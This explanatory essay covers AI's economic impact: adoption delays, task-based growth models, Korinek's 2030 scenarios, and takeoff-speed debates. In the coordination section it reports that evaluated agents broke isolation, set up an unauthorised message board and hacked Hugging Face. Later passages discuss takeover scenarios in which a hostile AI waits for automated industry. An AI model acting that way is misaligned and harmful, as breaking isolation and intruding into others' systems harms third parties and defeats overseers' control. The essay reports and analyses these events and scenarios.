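A new AI user is weaker evidence of productive use than a new PC was, because a firm that bought a PC in 1985 had spent serious money and had some reason to make it useful, whereas an employee can open a chatbot account and forget about it. Most American employees who use AI at work still don't use it every day. Lichtenberg, citing *The Economist*, reports that use among American workers even dipped after an early spike. Researchers at Harvard Business School have described "symbolic adoption", in which employees appear to comply with a demand to use AI while quietly undermining it.

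Peng's results give a more direct reason to distrust adoption figures. The industries that gained most from computers were those that invested most in redesigning their work, not the earliest adopters or the biggest spenders on hardware. So many people now use AI that access is no longer much of an obstacle. The hours of work AI handles and the number of procedures firms have changed because of it would be better signs of whether the gains are close than the number of users.

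A company can still come to rely heavily on AI quickly, as Anthropic has with Claude, which writes most of its code. Anthropic is not typical, since its staff understand the technology, their work is digital, and the company can change its own tools. But its example makes it hard to argue that reorganisation always takes a decade.

### AI as "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor based a general view of AI on these delays. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

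*AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process of its use spreading and society adapting. Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title illustrate the stages with programming. Language models led to AI code editors, which some people now use to make simple apps for themselves. In time, people might expect software to suit each individual. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't speed up the others by the same amount.

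The view that AI is a normal technology doesn't depend on how good any particular model is. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found it strange that some people had moved towards their position because GPT-5 disappointed them. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute their position. They acknowledge that their view can seem almost tautological, but it makes the testable prediction that large economic effects will take decades even if models keep improving quickly.

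The main reply is that AI could remove the speed limits. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicted that AI would begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models would make calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that even if a technology's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that the technology is like earlier ones. This is correct, and it limits what the histories of electricity and computers can prove, since neither an electric motor nor a PC could redesign a factory, as AI might.

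In their joint essay, both groups expected AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top human experts can, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that the results would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, but disagreed about whether that could happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies can't build such a system in a laboratory because it would need long practice in the world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. But they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

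Capability has since advanced faster than either group expected. The joint essay predicted that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently. This year's proofs of famous conjectures make that prediction look much too cautious, at least for mathematics. The economy has changed as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but *AI 2027* also expected slow diffusion at this stage, so current economic figures can't show which group is right about what comes next.

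Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their main claim. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative, but still think that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than capabilities will. They list the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the questions that need more evidence. They also announced a research organisation to study the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and its effects, on 10 November 2026, the same day the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027.

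### Good workers, poor colleagues

AI agents may also lack the ability to coordinate, which few benchmarks measure. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, a Google DeepMind essay also titled *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that AI has to pass two thresholds, one for competence at individual tasks and one for coordination between agents. Since firms do most of the economy's work, an AI that outperforms any one employee may still lose to a well-organised team.

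The model behind the essay appears in *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026). Its main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. The product needs both skills, so the weaker one holds back the whole. The model captures this with a harmonic mean:

competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI could therefore beat the average person, who scores about 1.7, and still be far worse than a team.

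Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. People in a bigger firm can specialise more, but they also spend more time in meetings and lose more information when they hand work over. In the example:

best firm size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

At a coordination level of 0.75, the level for coders and writers, the best size is 6 workers. At 0.9 it is about 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, because every extra worker makes the others more productive. AI agents might reach that level, since copies of one model can share all their working notes and pursue the same goal.

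| Type of AI | Task skills | Coordination | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Like the average person's | Like the average person's | Everyone keeps a job, but coders' and writers' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30 |
| "Supercompetent" AI | Better than anyone's | Below 1 | AI firms stay small; coders and writers earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48 |
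| "Supercooperative" AI | Not better than everyone's | Above 1 | One giant AI firm supplies the large market, and some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Superintelligence | Better than anyone's | Above 1 | One giant AI firm supplies the large market; coordinators lose their jobs, while coders and writers keep theirs in a small market |

Pay falls in the first row even though human teams are still better than AI. Firms can make as many copies of an AI as they like, which raises output and lowers its price, so each person's work is worth less. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before employment or market structure.

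The evidence so far doesn't support the idea that wages move before employment. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on Danish earnings, while American payroll records already show fewer jobs for young people in exposed occupations. In the model, wages adjust at once, but real employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff and can easily hire fewer new people. Wages might still move first if AI became a closer match for the average worker than it was when researchers collected those data.

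Job losses can also be more abrupt under different assumptions. In one version of the example, people leave work if they earn less than 1, AI's task skills stay at 4 and its coordination slowly improves. All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when firms staffed only by AI become cheaper and all twelve lose their jobs at once. Because coordination is still well short of 1 at that point, large job losses could come before giant AI firms.

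For now, AI agents seem to coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which groups of agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, often because they lost information in handovers or didn't check each other's work properly. In another study, adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39 to 70 per cent worse. Those models are now old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown credited coordination between agents with less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs. Brown's colleagues have found that agents trained together tend to end up working separately.

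One of their examples is more ambiguous. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown, because the agents acted on false beliefs and neglected their assigned tasks. But the joint attack also suggests that agents can coordinate, even if their developers can't yet direct them to do it usefully.

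The model can't show when any of these changes would happen, because it describes only where an economy would settle after firms and workers had fully adjusted, not how long that would take. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how to place a real AI system on its scale of coordination. Until researchers can measure this, firms and governments could have little warning before AI becomes good enough at coordination to compete with whole companies.

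## How fast could the economy grow once AI can do most cognitive work?

Published estimates range from a change too small to notice to an economy that doubles every year. In the standard economic model, AI that did all cognitive work at no cost would multiply output by about 2.6 to 7, depending on how much new capital firms could build. Spread over 15 years, that would add roughly 6 to 14 percentage points to annual growth. Growth would keep accelerating only if machines also took over most physical work and research.

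### A model made of tasks

Economists often describe an economy as a list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or laying a pipe, that people or machines can do. If AI makes some tasks cheap, the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. A housebuilder who gets free drawings, for example, still needs the same number of bricklayers for each house. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 per cent fall in the price of a task leads firms to use only about 5 per cent more of it.

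With this elasticity, output is a weighted harmonic mean, like the competence of the coders and writers in the previous section:

output = 1 ÷ [*s* ÷ *x* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *z*]

*s* is the share of spending that goes to tasks AI can do. *x* is the amount of those tasks the economy completes, compared with before AI, and *z* is the same measure for all other tasks. Output, *x* and *z* all start at 1.

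Suppose *s* is 50 per cent and AI does its tasks for nothing. *x* becomes so large that *s* ÷ *x* all but disappears, and output is *z* ÷ 0.5. If everyone else carries on as before, *z* is still 1 and output doubles. But the people and machines that used to do AI's tasks can now help with the rest. That doubles *z* as well, so output rises fourfold. In general:

highest output = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)²

This is a ceiling for an economy with no more workers or capital than before. The growth rate it allows depends on how long the change takes.

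| Share of tasks that become free | Highest output (start = 1) | Extra growth a year over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 4.3% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 2.0 | 15% | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4 | 32% | 15% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 100 | 151% | 58% | 26% |

Automating 30 per cent of tasks could therefore produce explosive growth if it happened in five years, but only a long, healthy boom if it took twenty. In both cases the extra growth stops once output reaches the ceiling, unless AI learns to do more tasks.

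The ceiling on output is very sensitive to the elasticity, σ. If σ is below 1, the ceiling is 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 − σ).

| Elasticity | 30% of tasks free | 50% free | 90% free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.4 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 4.2 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Most of this difference appears only when AI is extremely cheap. If AI makes 30 per cent of tasks ten times cheaper, output rises 1.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and twofold at an elasticity of 1. If it makes them a thousand times cheaper, output doubles at 0.5 and rises almost eightfold at 1. The elasticity therefore matters much less for the next few years than for what superintelligence could eventually do.

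If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output grows more when AI is fairly good at many tasks than when it is perfect at a few. Making 60 per cent of tasks ten times cheaper multiplies output by 2.9, more than making 30 per cent of tasks free would.

Nobody knows the elasticity well. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5, a value that goes back to an estimate for just three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

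Their figures also give an upper limit on the gain from automating all cognitive work. About 62 per cent of American workers are in what they call cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, and workers receive about 60 per cent of all income. If AI did all of that work at no cost, *s* would be about 37 per cent (0.62 × 0.60) and output could rise 2.6-fold. This assumes a fixed amount of capital. If investors kept adding machines and buildings until returns fell back to normal, only people would be scarce. The relevant share would then be 62 per cent, and output could rise about sevenfold, but building the seven times as much capital this requires could take decades. Both figures are too high, because the cognitive occupations include nurses and teachers, whose work is partly physical.

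### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use a task model to describe the American economy at the start of 2030 under scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September. Anthropic sells AI, but the team took comments from economists, including Acemoglu, who expect much less from AI.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and then differ in their assumptions. Each task counts in proportion to the wages firms pay for it.

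| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all human tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain when they use it | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that needs no worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
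| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The model uses these inputs to calculate output, pay and jobs. In the "Without AI" scenario, GDP keeps growing at 2 per cent a year.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with the path without AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
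| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive jobs, compared with mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

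Hulten's theorem, the basis of Acemoglu's estimate, gives the approximate gain in efficiency:

rise in total factor productivity ≈ labour share × tasks AI can affect × use × gain

In the substantial scenario, that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent (0.45 is the 57 per cent gain expressed as a logarithm). GDP rises by more than 8 per cent because AI also makes capital more profitable, and firms end up with 14 per cent more of it. More than half of the additional output comes from this extra capital.

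Pay diverges because AI reduces demand for cognitive workers while making other workers scarcer. If architects can produce twice as many designs, builders have more to build. Displaced office workers could move into building and other expanding occupations, but a programmer needs time to retrain as an electrician, so unemployment rises in the meantime. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Nearly the whole gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 per cent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the government could restore cognitive workers' lost income by transferring about 9 per cent of GDP to them, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare.

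Several of these results depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. In the extreme scenario, if employers cut cognitive workers' pay immediately, those workers' wages end up 42 per cent lower than they would be without AI, but their unemployment rate is only 2.6 per cent. If pay hardly adjusts, their wages end up slightly higher than without AI and their unemployment rate reaches 24 per cent. The effect on the average wage ranges from a fall of 9 per cent to a rise of 30 per cent, depending on how easily the economy can add capital.

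The amount of capital is the least believable part of the extreme scenario. In that scenario, the economy has 56 per cent more capital in 2030 than it would have had without AI. Since capital is worth about 3.5 years of output in the model, the difference comes to roughly $65 trillion. The five largest technology companies plan to spend at most $828 billion this year. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply, and argue that companies can build data centres quickly and raise money for them around the world. Their argument is reasonable for a few trillion dollars, but much less so for $65 trillion. With no extra capital, GDP would be at most about 13 per cent higher than without AI.

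AI's share of all human tasks would also have to rise from 1.4 to 30 per cent in three and a half years, doubling about every nine and a half months. Given how slowly firms have reorganised so far, this seems unlikely without a large jump in what AI can do unaided. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, acknowledges that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

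But the model also leaves out some things that could make growth faster. It includes no rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030, and no feedback from research to automation. AI does speed up research in the model, but even in the extreme scenario this adds only 0.6 per cent to the stock of ideas by 2030, because much research still needs physical work and ideas take decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, and Anthropic reports that more than one reviewer thought the model might understate AI's effect on technological progress.

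The scenarios look too smooth because the model also leaves out recessions, financial crises, catastrophes, and the further job losses that occur when unemployed people spend less. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was really a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios, but in August they asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI. The median answers gave results close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 per cent higher by 2030. However, most respondents have no special knowledge of how quickly firms will adopt AI.

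Economic data can't yet show which of the three scenarios is closest, because almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Modest growth in 2026 and 2027 would fit all of them.

### What explosive growth would require

Adding machines normally brings diminishing returns, because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines could do every task, including building more machines, that limit would disappear and output would grow in step with capital:

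growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Full automation wouldn't be enough to make the economy grow fast. Suppose the economy invests 20 per cent of its output, capital is worth 3.5 years of output, as it is today, and 5 per cent of that capital wears out each year. The economy would then grow by less than 1 per cent a year (0.20 ÷ 3.5 − 0.05). To grow at 15 per cent with the same investment and wear, it would need machines that each year produced output worth as much as they cost. Cheap, capable robots might do that, but even a very clever chatbot can't.

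Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies an economy with AI that can do all valuable work given enough compute. Some of that work is a bottleneck, which means that growth can't continue without more of it. Energy, food and scientific research are likely examples. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, because the economy can keep growing even if people do no more of it. Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work. From then on, output depends on the sum of compute and human labour, not their product:

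output = *A* × (compute + human work, measured in compute)

Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of compute. When the economy also has 100 units of compute, doubling that compute raises output by 50 per cent. When it has 10,000 units, doubling them raises output by 99 per cent, so output grows almost as fast as compute. People still earn wages, which are higher on average than before, but their share of income falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent and keeps falling.

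Restrepo cites estimates that the world's total compute rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29 per cent a year. But when AI has to do physical work, "compute" in the model also includes the energy and machinery it needs, and those have never grown nearly that fast, so the figure is not a forecast of 29 per cent growth.

Restrepo finds no singularity, even when AI does all the science. This result depends on his assumption that economic growth doesn't speed up the growth of compute. If a richer economy built data centres faster, the extra compute would raise output, which would pay for still more compute, and growth could keep accelerating.

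Korinek and colleagues point to two models that include this kind of feedback. In 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that automating research could in theory produce a singularity, and in 2026, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek studied an acceleration driven by research. This feedback runs through the whole economy, unlike the loop inside AI companies discussed earlier. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output pays for more research, and that research improves technology again.

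A rough calculation shows when each round of this loop would be bigger than the last. Suppose machines do all the research, and tasks in the rest of the economy combine with an elasticity of 1. Once firms have added capital to match, a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output by 1 per cent divided by labour's share of tasks. Research spending rises by the same percentage. But ideas get harder to find, and on the estimate that Korinek and colleagues use, research has to increase by 3.1 per cent to bring each further 1 per cent improvement. So:

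size of each round, compared with the last = 1 ÷ (3.1 × labour's share of tasks)

When people do 60 per cent of tasks, each round is about half the size of the one before and the loop fades out, but when they do less than about 32 per cent, each round is bigger than the last and growth accelerates. On these assumptions, automating research and about half of the other work people do now would be enough for explosive growth.

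The weakest of these assumptions is the elasticity of 1, which rules out bottlenecks. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model that makes the same assumption, but explains that with bottlenecks, each additional AI worker would add less to output as AI workers became plentiful, and growth would trail off. Automating new tasks fast enough could offset this, but even then, an economy only just above the threshold might take many decades to show explosive growth.

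The economist Ben Jones found that experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit innovation even if AI intelligence were unlimited, according to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's introduction to a 2025 conference volume. He also concluded that AI has to cover a broad range of research tasks, because superintelligence at only a few would help much less. Scientists report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which is an early sign that experiments are a bottleneck.

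Past automation suggests a slow effect too. Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied American productivity growth task by task and found that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. Automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from workers to these faster-improving machines. If machines took over a further 10 per cent of tasks and kept improving that much faster than workers, annual growth would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti's model puts output just 4 per cent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100.

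Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* argues that growth is held back by "weak links", the tasks that improve most slowly. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because the rest of their work has not sped up nearly as much. Jones still thinks AI could raise growth above the 2 per cent a year that America has averaged for 150 years. However, if AI can automate the remaining weak links too, the transistor comparison will be a poor guide, because no earlier computer could do that.

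### The case for 4 to 5 per cent

People in AI companies expect much faster growth than this. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects some of their predictions. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15 per cent a year. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks it could reach 30 per cent or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas has advised people to plan for an economy that doubles in the 2030s, perhaps more than once.

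The economists Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, and they accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth. But they consider annual growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast. That would still double the economy in about 15 years.

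They argue that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and development, so technology improves explosively.

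The assumption about spending is the least obvious and perhaps the most important, because real GDP growth weights each improvement by how much people spend on the product. Suppose half of all spending goes on tasks that AI then makes a hundred times cheaper. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, their share of spending falls from 50 to 9 per cent. A 10 per cent cut in their cost would have added about 5 per cent to output at the start, but now it adds less than 1 per cent. Growth comes to depend on whatever AI can't do, such as physical work, or on services that people want from another person.

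How much people will pay for human contact is hard to predict. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor. This argument is persuasive for medicine, but less so for a wedding band or a football match, where people pay partly to watch other people perform.

*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an older worry about buyers. The writer Martin Ford argues that full automation would shrink the economy because workers are also consumers. Ford is right that spending could fall if wages fell suddenly. But the owners of capital would have more income, and if they spent or invested it, total demand could keep up. A government could also tax some of that income and pay it to people who had lost their jobs. A short-run slump is still possible, but the scenarios for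 2030 can't show one because their model doesn't include slumps.

Not all five assumptions seem necessary. The extreme scenario reaches 15 per cent growth even though AI hardly speeds up general research, so a short burst of double-digit growth doesn't need explosive progress in technology as a whole. It does need AI itself to improve very quickly, which Korinek and colleagues assume. Keeping growth that high for a decade would be much harder without automated research, because the economy would run out of tasks to automate.

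Moll has also bet on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless American real GDP per person rises by at least 15 per cent within a year, measured against its previous peak, by the end of 2033. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds from deep recessions. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked a total of $60,000 on the other side, against $240,000, most of which is Ho's.

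At those odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such a year above 20 per cent, so the people who bet on fast growth needn't think it likely. They may well put the chance higher than 20 per cent, though, because the winnings would be less useful if everyone had just become much richer. The extreme scenario would narrowly win them the bet, because its 15.4 per cent is a logarithmic rate, equal to about 16 per cent per person in ordinary terms.

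The bet doesn't test the whole disagreement. If the economy grew by 12 per cent a year from 2030 to 2033, Moll would win, even though he and Imas consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely.

### Where the two sides differ

Economists mostly forecast lower growth than technologists do, according to a collection by Tom Cunningham described in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) says that the two groups still disagreed widely even when they had incentives to find common ground. It suggests that their starting beliefs differ more than their beliefs about AI.

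That may be part of it, but there is a simpler explanation. In the task model, AI's effect on productivity is the product of how many tasks it can affect, how often people use it for them, and how much it helps. The extreme scenario's values are 2.5, 3 and 2.7 times the modest scenario's. None of these differences is outlandish, but together they make the effect about 20 times as large. People who disagree only moderately about each value can therefore forecast very different economies.

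Charles Jones helped write both the paper in which growth could reach 15 per cent by 2030 and the one that puts output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, which shows how much the inputs matter. Acemoglu's limit of a 0.66 per cent productivity gain over ten years fits the same framework, since the modest scenario produces a gain of about that size by 2030. But his limit now looks too low for a whole decade, because even in that scenario it would hold only if AI stopped spreading and improving soon after 2030.

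For growth over a longer period, the disagreement comes down to a few more quantities.

| What they disagree about | Growth stays in single digits if | Growth could explode if | What we know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | It is well below 1 | It is close to 1 or higher | Estimates fall on both sides of 1 |
| Physical work | Robots remain expensive or unreliable | Robots can do most of it and help build more robots | AI has changed building work very little |
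| Supply of capital | Saving and construction limit it | Machines quickly produce enough to pay for more machines | Data-centre spending is rising fast, but from a small share of all capital |
| Research | Experiments and approvals set the pace | Machines do nearly all of it, and ideas don't get much harder to find | Ideas have been getting harder to find |
| Speed of automation | Firms take decades to reorganise | AI takes over new tasks faster than bottlenecks form | Most firms have changed little so far |

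Moll and Imas have the better case for the next ten years or so, mainly because physical work and capital would still limit growth. Even with AI that could do any office job, the economy would need many more buildings, power stations and machines before output could grow several-fold. Their argument is weaker after that, because both limits would ease at once if robots became cheap and capable, and a superintelligence might be able to design them much sooner than people could.

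The share of work that AI does should provide an early warning. By the model's formulas, AI would be involved in about 2 per cent of human tasks at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4 per cent in the substantial one and 7 per cent in the extreme one. A good survey of how people spend their working hours could distinguish 2 per cent from 7 before the difference was clear in GDP.

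## Could superintelligence arrive before most industries have changed?

It could. If superintelligence arrives in the next two or three years, it will almost certainly come before most industries have changed, because few can reorganise that quickly. If it takes until the 2040s, weaker AI will probably have transformed much of the economy first. The order affects how much warning people can get from economic figures.

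Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk stems from different views on the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Many people who aren't very worried expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to change the physical world.

Superintelligence could arrive before most industries have changed if a few companies automate AI research first. GDP would still look ordinary at that point. Alternatively, AI could spread through ordinary work, with growth rising for years, so that the economy has already changed by the time superintelligence arrives.

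### The case for industry first

In a 2018 definition quoted by AI Impacts, Paul Christiano called a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, about six times the world economy's usual pace. Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse AI would be easier to build than a superintelligence and nearly as useful, so companies would build and sell it first. In his view, it would transform the economy before anything stronger existed.

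Even then, GDP would give only a few years' warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines AI that can perfectly replace people and that triples its total output every year. In the table, human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101 | – |
| 2 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 3 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
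| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output roughly doubles between years 1 and 5, so a little growth in human output is enough for this economy to pass Christiano's test. AI adds only 2 per cent to output in year 2, which could be mistaken for an ordinary upswing, but four years later output doubles in a single year. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the economy would fail the test badly, because AI would add only about an eighth to total output in the four years before the first year in which it doubled.

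The test also leaves out superintelligence, since it only compares two rates of growth. Suppose a company built a superintelligence in 2028, but it took until 2035 to build enough factories and robots for the economy to double in a year. World output could still double over four years before it doubled in one. The takeoff would then count as slow, even though superintelligence had arrived before most industries changed.

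Christiano was never certain that takeoff would be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reported in 2022 that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. In November 2026 he told Patel there was a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, a separate forecast from the 2022 one. World output won't double by late 2027, so if superintelligence does arrive by then, AI will have transformed research before the wider economy. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that his main short-term worry is that companies are automating AI development. Superintelligence within a year is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the 2018 test, which was that slightly worse systems would transform the economy first. Today's models would have to be those systems, and they have barely affected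 economic growth.

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a detailed economic case that industries would change first. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute only 0.4 percentage points of that to research and development. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. An AI company should therefore earn far more by automating ordinary jobs than by automating research.

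Erdil and Barnett also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six, such as writing grant applications, need abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do all 14 could do most other jobs too, so they expect several obvious waves of job losses before AI takes over research.

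Falling costs could change many industries even if models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $1,000 in ten years.

But the value of automating a job doesn't determine when someone will automate it. AI companies understand their own research better than any other work, they can change how they do it without persuading a customer, and they keep much of the benefit. Medical scientists are also a poor comparison for AI researchers, who work almost entirely on computers. So far, AI research seems to be ahead. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, while Korinek and colleagues put AI's share of all human tasks in the American economy at 1.4 per cent in mid-2026. The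 two figures measure different things, but ordinary jobs are clearly not being automated first.

Erdil has since moved to earlier dates. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work. In November, Erdil gave Patel a median of 2040 for full automation, about five years sooner.

### The case for research first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone, rejected Christiano's test in a 2021 exchange. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly died. He argued that AI could improve enormously without affecting GDP much. For example, scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one faster would help little if approval still took as long.

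Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what human evolution implies for AI. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brains as people by many biological measures, but only people build power stations. Yudkowsky concluded that a small improvement in an AI's design could likewise produce a huge jump in its abilities. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas companies constantly try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. His reply is persuasive for the models companies sell, but weaker for models a company develops mainly to do its own research, because their usefulness to everyone else could lag far behind their research ability.

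*AI 2027* describes a less abrupt version. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, coding agents set off an intelligence explosion in 2027, superintelligence arrives by early 2028, and AI has automated most of the economy by about 2029. A hostile AI couldn't act against people until about 2030, because it would first need enough automated industry to survive without them. The scenario therefore assumes that physical limits would constrain a superintelligence for only a year or two. Some of its authors expected automation to be slower.

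Research can change before other industries only if the feedback loop in AI research works without much new hardware. If AI researchers soon run short of computing power for experiments, they will have to wait for chip factories and power stations, and other industries will have time to change. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett think that if AI researchers and experiments were no easier to substitute for each other than that, a software-only explosion would die out before efficiency improved tenfold. They concede that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself.

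### Would the usual delays apply to a superintelligence?

Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology partly because people have to plan the changes, and a superintelligence could do the planning. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* points out that a firm adopting computers had to find IT staff, security experts and specialist software. AGI could do that work itself. It could start connecting itself to a firm's systems the day after the firm signed a contract, then teach the staff to use it.

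This would remove much of the delay, but not all of it. Alex Imas told Patel that replacing telephone operators with existing technology took about twenty years, from 1920 to 1940. A superintelligence could have planned the changeover in days, but someone would still have had to make and install the equipment.

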